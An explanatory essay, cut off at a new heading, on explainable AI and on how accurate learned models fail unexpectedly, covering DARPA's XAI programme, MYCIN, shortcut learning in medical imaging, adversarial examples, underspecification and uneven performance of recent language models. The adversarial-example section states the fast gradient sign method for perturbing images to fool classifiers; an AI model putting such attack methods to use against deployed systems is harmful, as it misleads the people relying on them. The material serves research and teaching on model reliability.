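# Explainable AI as a Remedy for Surprising Errors and Misplaced Trust in Learned Models

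## What was explainable AI meant to achieve?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to help people understand the machine-learning systems they depend on. Its best-known statement of purpose is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a funding announcement from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted systems that predicted about as well as the best ones available and whose users could tell when to believe them. Programs had printed reasons for their advice since the 1970s, but by 2016 giving reasons had become harder because the programs that worked best no longer contained rules written by people.

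### Learned models and test accuracy

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. A programmer chooses a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the outputs agree with the known answers for a large collection of examples. The user typically gets only a label and a probability from such a model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the programme's manager Gunning (2017), gives the example of a model that outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.93.

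Developers judge a model mainly by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on data held back from training. If it classifies 950 of 1,000 held-back photographs correctly, its test accuracy is 95 per cent. This figure estimates how often the model will be right on new cases of the same kind. Because it is an average, it does not show which 50 photographs the model got wrong, whether they had anything in common, or what in the pictures led to the 950 correct answers. It is also a weak guide to accuracy on photographs from a different source.

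Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a fitted weight, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The first layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of every pixel, and the last layer produces the answer. Anyone who has the model file can read every weight and, given enough time, redo the arithmetic. But a network may have millions of weights, a single output can depend on a great many of them, and training leaves no record of what any of them means. DARPA describes such techniques as building models of the world "in their own internal representations". In a black-box model, people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other.

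### Expert systems and their traces

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s did not have this difficulty. A group at Stanford built MYCIN to advise physicians on infections, and encoded specialists' medical judgement in its if-then rules. Under Rule 009, for example, a negative Gram stain and a spherical shape are strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that an organism is *Neisseria*.

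Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN turned its rules into explanations. MYCIN asked the physician questions during a consultation, and the physician could type WHY instead of answering. In one session, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the physician typed WHY, MYCIN displayed Rule 037. It had already established that the organism was a Gram-negative rod with a particular tolerance for oxygen, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displayed Rule 003, which used that category to work out the organism's identity. To trace the reasoning in the other direction, the physician could type HOW and the number of a premise. MYCIN then showed the rule behind that premise, or a reminder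 that the physician had supplied the fact in answer to an earlier question, such as question 11.

These explanations required surprisingly little machinery. The builders composed all the rules from a library of 60 standard pieces, each with a template for translating it into English. The program kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including why a rule had failed. It displayed the same rule it had run, so the explanation was what later researchers called faithful, meaning that it reflected what the program had computed.

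An explanation could be faithful and still leave the reader unsatisfied. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, in which the explanation facility could do little for a student. For example, one rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not justify it, because that reason was not in the rule base. Nor could the program give a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another, since it tried the relevant rules in the order people had entered them. Gunning and Aha made the same complaint about early systems in general in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), writing that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

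*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter the MYCIN group published in 1984, lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as the group's reasons for wanting explanations. It mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice. It also makes an early version of the argument from trust, that people will more readily trust a system's conclusions on new cases if they have followed how it reached its conclusions on several test cases and found the process reasonable. This argument is for increasing trust, while DARPA later set the harder goal of having users withhold trust when the system is wrong.

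Rule-based systems offered a readable chain of inference, but they lost ground because, according to DARPA, they were too expensive to build and too brittle for the complexities of the real world. Learned models performed better but didn't provide such a chain, which is why DARPA's announcement calls the problem of explainability "to some extent, the result of AI's success".

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

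Researchers can try to get something like MYCIN's printout from a learned model in two ways. They can restrict the learning procedure so that it yields an interpretable model, which a person can follow directly. Examples are a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Or they can leave the black box as it is and produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards, either with a separate method or with the model itself.

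Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. An interpretable model might reject an applicant because their income is below one threshold and their existing debt is above another. Those two comparisons are the entire computation, and a clerk can repeat them. A neural network might reject the same applicant, and a post-hoc method might give the same two reasons, even though the network also used over two hundred other entries in the file. Those reasons might summarize the network's computation fairly, or the decision might have depended mostly on the applicant's postcode. Someone has to check whether the post-hoc explanation is faithful, whereas the interpretable model needs no such check because the explanation is the model itself.

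Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) frames the distinction as two questions, how the model works and what else it can tell us. Lipton calls the first transparency, and it can be more or less complete. A person may grasp the model as a whole, understand its individual components, or understand only the algorithm that trained it. Someone can understand the components without grasping the whole, as with a decision tree of ten thousand branches, where every branch is readable but nobody can hold the tree in mind. Post-hoc accounts, which address the second question, vary just as much, and some state no reasons at all. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes methods that use the trained model to find the training examples most similar to a given case and present them as the explanation. Lipton adds that the two categories overlap, since some post-hoc analysis tries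 to uncover what particular parameters do, which is part of how the model works.

### DARPA's announcement of 2016

DARPA published its announcement on 10 August 2016 and invited proposals for a four-year programme. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divides the goal into two parts. Researchers were to produce more explainable models "while maintaining a high level of learning performance (prediction accuracy)", and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the resulting systems. Because the trust had to be appropriate, a system that won its users' confidence regardless of its errors would fail the second part.

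The two parts belong together because DARPA believed that accuracy trades off against explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the presentation to prospective applicants the next day, showed this trade-off on a chart with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The explainability axis was labelled "notional", so the chart shows an assumption rather than measurements.

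The explanations were meant for end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA gave two examples. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large collections of data, and has to decide which items deserve more resources and which to report as evidence. The other is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system, such as an unmanned aircraft, and has to decide how to use it on future missions. Their needs differ more than DARPA's announcement suggests. The analyst judges one output at a time, while the operator has to judge a whole system in advance, for situations that have not yet arisen. A good explanation of a past flight may be of limited use to the operator.

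Gunning expressed the user's needs as six questions to the machine. Two are about a single decision: why the system made it and why it rejected the alternatives. Three are about the system as a whole: when it succeeds, when it fails, and when a user can trust it. The last is how the user can correct a mistake.

In the programme's standard illustration, a future explainable system identifies a cat and adds that it has fur, whiskers and claws. This explains why the system identified a cat, but it is much less clear how anyone could use the explanation to tell when the system fails.

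The announcement sketched three strategies for the models themselves. Deep explanation meant modifying neural networks so that they learn features people can name, or generate explanations along with their answers. The second strategy, interpretable models, meant developing techniques that learn models with a more readable or causal structure. Model induction meant experimenting with any model as a black box, observing which inputs produce which outputs, and inferring an approximate model that people can understand. DARPA offered these as examples, and applicants could combine them or propose something else.

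Each development team had to build both a readable model and an explanation interface, the part of the system that the user sees and can question. A separate team was to summarise what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be. If the computational model had worked, developers could have screened explanations without recruiting people for every test.

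DARPA acknowledged that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was "a research challenge in its own right", and proposed a series of increasingly difficult levels. At the lowest level, a system explains its individual decisions. At a higher level, it conveys the strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. At the highest level, users can identify and correct the model's mistakes, which according to the announcement was beyond most learning techniques of the time.

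Gunning's slides sort the corresponding measures into five groups. User satisfaction is a rating of how clear and useful an explanation seems. Mental model tests check the user's understanding of how the system works, including whether the user can predict what it will do and knows how to intervene. Task performance measures whether the user's decisions improve. Trust assessment covers whether the user's trust and future use of the system are appropriate. Correctability, which the slides mark as extra credit, covers finding and fixing errors. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a user can rate an explanation as perfectly clear and still predict the system badly, which would make the rating of little use for the programme's purpose.

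### What came of the programme

Work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha count eleven development teams, of which five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. Among them, a group led from the University of Texas at Dallas built probabilistic logic models, which are interpretable by design. Texas A&M used a deep network to make predictions and a simpler model to explain them, and Rutgers explained classifications by selecting instructive training examples. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. By 2019 it had reviewed the literature, developed measures of the quality of explanations and drawn up a model of the explanation process that showed where to apply those measures.

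The Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator, and its experimental design was sensible. Users were to perform a task with the explainable system giving full, partial or no explanations, and with a conventional state-of-the-art system that gave none. Comparing the explainable system with and without explanations isolates what the explanations contribute, while comparing it with the conventional system shows whether the developers gave up accuracy to provide them. The announcement had acknowledged from the beginning that explanations might affect users' performance "positively or negatively".

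By 2021 the programme had tested its systems with about 12,700 people, according to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA. Of these, 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for example on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. About 85 per cent of the participants were therefore unsupervised, and their behaviour is not a safe guide to how analysts and test pilots would behave.

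Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make users perform worse. Turek's list gives no effect sizes. The preference for explanations reflects user satisfaction, the easiest of the measures to satisfy. The finding about wrong outputs is closest to what DARPA had asked for, because appropriate trust depends on what users do when the system errs. The slides also report that users trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations, but this does not show whether the extra trust went to the right outputs.

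Individual projects had more specific results. In work by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw chest images together with examples chosen to show how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). They could then predict the algorithm's verdict better than they could predict the condition itself, which suggests that the examples had taught them something specifically about the algorithm. A Berkeley technique compared the parts of an image that led to a classification with the evidence the classifier had learned to use in training, and revised the answer where the two disagreed. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on photographs of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. The technique made the classifier more accurate without requiring users to understand anything.

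DARPA returned to the subject in February 2026, when it opened a programme that aims to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning, the branch of AI that uses explicit logical inference, so that proofs accompany a system's conclusions (DARPA, *CLARA*, 2026). *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) lists weak explainability among the disadvantages of machine learning and strong explainability among the advantages of automated reasoning, whose own drawback is narrow applicability. The slides' example of a good explanation is a proof that a rule-based program produced for a query about a US banking regulation, in a format similar to MYCIN's explanations. Grosof manages the new programme and was addressing potential applicants, so the ratings come from an advocate of logical methods. Even so, almost ten years after the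 original announcement, DARPA was still soliciting proposals on the premise that learned models are hard to explain.

### The argument in steps

The case for explanation as a remedy runs as follows.

1. The most accurate learned models are opaque, so people cannot follow how they get from input to output.
2. These models make mistakes that their users do not foresee.
3. A user who sees only the output cannot tell a mistaken output from a correct one.
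4. Users therefore trust the model too much or too little: they accept some wrong outputs (overreliance) and reject some right ones (underreliance).
5. An explanation shows the user the grounds on which the model produced its output.
6. Users who can see the grounds accept outputs that rest on good ones and reject outputs that rest on bad ones, so that reliance comes to follow correctness.

DARPA never set out its reasoning in quite this form, but its documents state or presuppose each step. The closest version is a diagram in Gunning's 2017 progress report. It shows an explanation revising the user's mental model, the revised mental model enabling better performance, and appropriate trust replacing the user's initial trust or mistrust.

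Even if learned models make surprising errors and users misplace their trust in them, explanations may not solve these problems. An explanation shows why a model produced an output only if it is faithful, and a plausible but unfaithful one could leave the user worse off than no explanation. The user must also be able to recognise bad reasons. An analyst who learns that a model flagged a truck as military because of snow in the background can see the mistake. But the analyst learns very little if the model relied on the shape of the chassis, which is a sensible feature to use whether or not the truck is military. Explanations should therefore help most when a wrong output comes from visibly bad reasons, and how much they help overall depends on how often models fail in that way.

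DARPA's 2016 announcement lists problems that engineers knew long before neural networks. For analysts, it mentions false alarms, which they must prune, and model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world moves away from the training data. For test operators, it mentions operating conditions that depart from the design specifications and missions that nobody anticipated. A simple tally of errors over time will often reveal drift without any explanation. By 2019 the programme had also taken up a stranger problem. Gunning and Aha wrote that users need to explore boundary cases, including ways people can spoof deep networks. The stronger case for explainable AI came from machine-learning researchers, who found highly accurate models making mistakes that look absurd to a person, on inputs that no one would have thought difficult.

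## How do accurate models fail in ways people do not expect?

Test accuracy is a weak guide to how a model will perform in new conditions, because developers usually pick the test data at random from the same collection as the training data. The two sets therefore share the same peculiarities, such as the cameras, the hospitals and the habits of whoever took the pictures. A pattern that holds only in that collection will produce correct answers as often in the test as in training, but will fail elsewhere.

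### Shortcuts

Because training rewards only correct answers on the examples, a model can learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs and relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous, so the ink was an excellent predictor, but it is useless for a patient no doctor has examined yet.

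In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them on images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data and from other hospitals. The 158,323 X-rays came from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana, partly because most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

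The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on held-back images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

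Even the 0.931 is misleading, because the same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because over nine-tenths of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about four-fifths of the patients without pneumonia came from the NIH, so telling the hospitals apart was often enough to rank a patient with pneumonia above one without. A model that ignored the images and scored each patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

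A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

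To check whether the pneumonia networks used this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 per cent in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
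| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital carried no information about the diagnosis, the network did equally well at the training hospitals and in Indiana. Otherwise, networks with higher test scores had lower scores in Indiana, so a developer who chose among these five networks by test score would have picked the worst one for a new hospital. The Indiana figures are rough because the collection there had only 39 cases of pneumonia. In the main experiment, performance fell significantly in only three of five comparisons, and the network trained on both hospitals still did better in Indiana than the networks trained on one, although pooling the data made the test score a much poorer guide to performance there.

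The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several teams reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays, but they had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a training set the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and other places online and 112,120 images from the NIH. They built a second set from hospital images from the region of Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on either set reached an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from that set, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other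 set.

Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the left and right markers, among other things, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size changed the output as much.

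Testing at a new hospital catches many shortcuts but not all of them. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network may infer a patient's sex from the X-ray, which would raise its measured accuracy wherever the disease is more common in one sex. Zech and colleagues give a worse example, in which a network learns to detect collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tubes used to treat them. This would work in most hospitals but fail for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis.

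The COVID-19 networks probably did little direct harm. According to Allen School (2021), the news service of DeGrave's computer science school, their clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test. Careful data collection also helps prevent shortcuts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained networks to detect particular shortcuts. The networks detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a COVID-19 collection that computer scientists had compiled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

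Other shortcuts reflect real biology, so handling the images more carefully will not remove them. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from four cancer types. A model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead detect microsatellite instability, another tumour feature that often occurs alongside them. Its predictions are then accurate only for patients in whom the two go together.

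### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and others found that networks misclassified photographs after changes too small for people to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later offered a simple explanation of why they exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

Suppose a model multiplies each of the n numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every number by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so every change raises the sum. If the weights have an average size of m, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect increases with the number of numbers in the image even though each changes by only ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum would rise by about 10.5, which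 could easily change the classification. Random noise of the same size usually has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases in the sum mostly cancel.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the altered image x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

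Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the error that training reduces by adjusting those weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how the error would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and the sign function keeps only whether the error would rise or fall. The attack leaves the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the error. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can instead reduce the error for that label, a variant that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

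In the best-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent probability after a change with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Such high probabilities are typical of these errors. In a test on handwritten digits, with larger changes that still left the digits easy for people to read, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, so a user who relied on the stated probability would have had no warning.

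Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, which passes a weighted sum through a fixed function. Its error rate in telling a 3 from a 7 rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The researchers printed the model's weights as a picture, which anyone can do, and remarked that the most damaging pattern does not look related to 3s and 7s to a human observer. This complicates the case for explainable AI, which tends to treat opacity and surprising errors as one problem. All of this model's weights are open to inspection, but it fails in the same way as a deep network, and looking at the weights does not help a person foresee the failure.

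Training on altered images reduced the error rate on such attacks from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent in a network of the same kind, although the remaining wrong answers had an average confidence of 81.4 per cent. Image classifiers also do worse than people on pictures with random noise, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that this weakness and the vulnerability to attacks have the same cause. On this view, the attacker searches for mistakes that the model would also make, less often, under random noise.

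### Photographs that nobody altered

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that image classifiers can fail without an attacker. They collected ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. The set is named after ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training and comparing classifiers, but its pictures came from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The researchers downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object, discarded every one that a common network, ResNet-50, classified correctly, and chose clear pictures by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs, had 8,925 left after discarding those the network got right, and kept 80.

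DenseNet-121, the type of network used in the chest X-ray studies, classified only about 2 per cent of the ImageNet-A pictures correctly, even though it was not used to select them. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 per cent right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 kinds of object. The researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90 per cent, based on their own graduate students.

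The 2 per cent figure does not measure how often a network fails in normal use, since the researchers had removed the easy pictures. It does show that different networks share weaknesses. Many of the errors seem to come from shortcuts. Networks associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels because they had often appeared together in training. Other errors are harder to explain. In successive pictures of a swimming alligator, the network's answer jumped between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

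Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds were an important cause of errors on these images. To reduce the background's influence, they used object detection, which locates an object before naming it. One such system reached 53.95 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a good part of the difficulty came from the objects' surroundings.

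### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks trained in the same way on the same data often have different faults, so bad data is not the whole problem. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Similarly, a system of equations with more unknowns than equations has many solutions and no grounds for preferring one. Some of the models may have learned what the developer intended and others may not, but the developer cannot tell which from their test scores.

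In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one.

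The researchers found the same thing in a medical system designed for real use, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model performed similarly on the camera types in the training data but varied more on a new type. For two of the copies, the researchers compared the predicted probabilities with the actual frequency of disease. The results for the two copies were very similar on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the extra variation was larger than chance would readily explain.

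Language models of the time behaved similarly. Copies of BERT, an early language model, were trained with different random seeds, and all identified what a pronoun referred to with 96.0 to 96.5 per cent accuracy. But the copies differed by seed in how much they relied on stereotyped links between gender and occupation.

Underspecification complicates any inspection of a model, including inspection through explanations. Developers retrain their models regularly, and a check that found no fault in last year's copy may not hold for this year's, even if the data and the test score are unchanged. But if some of the equally accurate models behave well under new conditions, developers can look for those without giving up accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues recommend doing this with stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a specific behaviour that matters in practice.

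### Strange errors

*Learning to Live with Strange Error*, by the philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), calls the mistakes that surprise people most "strange errors". A strange error is both subtle and radical. It is subtle if it results from a change in the input that people either miss or consider irrelevant to the task, and radical if people who knew the right answer would find the given answer radically wrong. The panda classified as a gibbon is a subtle error, but whether it is radical is open to dispute, since both animals are furry mammals. The paper also uses a case invented by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus.

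Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace radicality to a difference in how people and models order categories by similarity. A classifier gives every category a probability, and if something in the picture lowers the correct category's probability enough, the model picks the runner-up instead. For people, the runner-up to an elephant is something like a hippopotamus. That ordering comes from human psychology, and standard training does little to enforce it. The usual measure of error depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct label, so the penalty is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a hippopotamus or to a cube. The model's runner-up may therefore be a category that no person would consider.

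The two orderings still overlap a good deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues collected the hard photographs for ImageNet-A, some confusions recurred often, such as Persian cat with lynx, which a person can easily understand. They limited each confusion to 15 pictures because they wanted a variety of errors, so the dataset probably makes classifiers look stranger than they are.

An ordinary error lacks at least one of the two properties. A classifier that mistakes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier makes an error many dog owners would make, and one that misreads a badly blurred photograph fails for an obvious reason. Users can anticipate such errors and allow for them, for instance by having a second person check blurred pictures. The definition also excludes some very surprising failures. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a mistake can be radical when a model has only two possible answers,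 as a pneumonia detector does. The X-ray networks' errors had a subtle cause, but each on its own looked like an ordinary misdiagnosis, which makes them harder to notice than a cube called a hippopotamus, and arguably more dangerous.

As an example of a strange error in medicine, Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases and diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis because of some inscrutable pattern in the image. The example is not wholly convincing, since both are serious conditions affecting the brain or its lining, and specialists might disagree about whether the error is radical or just an ordinary mistake. How radical an error is depends on who is judging, and the difference between radical and ordinary errors is one of degree.

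Some apparent errors are faults in the labels. A photograph may show several objects while its label names only one, so a model that names another is marked wrong for a correct answer. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorise the categories and check pictures by hand. Labelling rules can also vary from place to place. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a patient as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital only because that hospital defines "positive" differently.

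DeGrave and colleagues tested this possibility for COVID-19 by relabelling the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. Performance still dropped, so shortcuts are the better explanation. Without a check like this, a drop in accuracy does not show that the model is at fault.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that nobody can systematically anticipate strange errors until there is a theory of which input patterns cause them, and they use this to discuss when a model's output justifies belief. But their argument relies on image classifiers from the previous decade, and image classifiers have changed a lot since then.

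### Image models since 2025

The problem has largely disappeared on ImageNet-A. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) classifies 92.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, slightly above the estimate for people and far above the 2 per cent of 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that another vision model comes close behind, and that it is the most robust of the models compared on corrupted pictures. The improvement came with larger networks and far more varied data, which for Perception Encoder meant 5.4 billion captioned images from public sources, and neither model relies on a special defence.

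Model size still affects performance. The smallest version of Perception Encoder, with about a twentieth of the largest version's parameters for processing images, scores 62.4 per cent. People who run a small model on a phone or a camera may still see failures that no longer occur in the leading models.

The 92.6 per cent score is also limited evidence of robustness. The photographs come from public websites, so a training set of billions of web images may contain some of them. More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs to expose the blind spots of ResNet-50. A new model that scores highly does not share those blind spots, but a search through millions of photographs might well find others. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also does not measure resistance to an attacker who computes a perturbation for the specific model.

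The older evidence suggests that scale has not removed underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger network that was first trained on many more images. Its accuracy on pixelated pictures was far higher, averaging 55.5 per cent. But its copies still varied much more on damaged pictures than on the standard test, and on pictures with altered contrast they varied more than the smaller network's copies.

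Shortcuts in medical data depend little on the quality of the model. If all the positive cases come from one hospital, a better network will be at least as good as a weaker one at recognising that hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that simpler models did no better at new hospitals, so excessive complexity did not cause the problem. The remedy has to be a change in the data or the choice of task.

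### Uneven failures in language models

The leading language models, many of which can also read images, succeed at very demanding tasks but fail at some that look easier. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) calls this pattern jagged intelligence. A strong result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on a similar one.

*AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computer-generated visual puzzles, inspired by children's puzzles and cognitive tests, that require careful looking but almost no knowledge. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 98.3 per cent of the counting puzzles right but only 63.3 per cent of the mazes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better on the mazes, with 78.3 per cent, but got only 55.0 per cent on a task called Glyph, where Gemini got 81.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 86.7 per cent on counting to 36.7 per cent on Glyph. Each figure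 rests on 60 puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the differences between tasks here are large. The generator also produces hard versions with more objects and longer paths, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a failure at something a child could do.

The same experiments include a modern example of a test score that overstates a model's ability. Han and colleagues used their own method to train a small model, PaliGemma 2, on 600,000 of these puzzles. It solved 93.2 per cent of the mazes, more than any of the large commercial models, and averaged 75.2 per cent across all six tasks. When the researchers made the puzzles harder or changed their appearance or the rules for generating them, the average fell to 43.9 per cent. Gemini, which had no such special training, fell only from 86.1 to 74.7. Some of the decline reflects the greater difficulty, but the specialised model lost almost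 three times as many points as Gemini.

A model's weakness on logic puzzles can disappear quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 three leading models each attempted 200 very hard Sudokus, 200 puzzles of a type called Snowflake and 200 large mazes, and solved none. In October newer models solved the hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, in under a minute, but still made mistakes on the Sudokus and mazes. Most of the wrong Sudoku answers broke a basic rule, for example by repeating a digit in a row. The most common fault in the mazes was a path that reached the goal but was not the shortest.

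A repeated digit is an odd mistake for a model that can nearly solve a Sudoku, but anyone who knows the rules can spot it in seconds. Users are much more likely to accept the overlong maze path, even though it is the more ordinary error, because it looks entirely reasonable and they would have to solve the maze again to find the fault.

Models can also pass tests of a concept and then fail to apply it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview of where people still outperform AI, cites work from 2025 that calls this "Potemkin understanding". Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village in 2014, because they work on natural data but fail elsewhere. Exams work for people because someone who can explain a concept can usually also use it. If a model can explain concepts it can't use, a good exam result is much weaker evidence of what it can do.

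*Cognitive Dark Matter* concedes that developers may fix any particular example before readers see it, but its concern is the type of failure. People can work with a colleague whose weaknesses they know, but they find it hard to accommodate a system that fails unpredictably. Rapid improvement relieves part of this problem, but it also makes users' knowledge of a model's weaknesses go out of date. Someone who learned in April 2026 that the leading models could not solve Snowflake puzzles was right to ignore their answers then, but by October would have been rejecting answers that were almost always correct.

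## When is trust in a model appropriate?

Users can end up trusting a model too little just because it has improved, as with the Snowflake puzzles. Psychologists had studied misplaced trust for decades before DARPA asked for users who "appropriately trust" their systems. They mostly studied people who worked with autopilots, alarms and other automation that engineers had programmed by hand.

### Misuse and disuse

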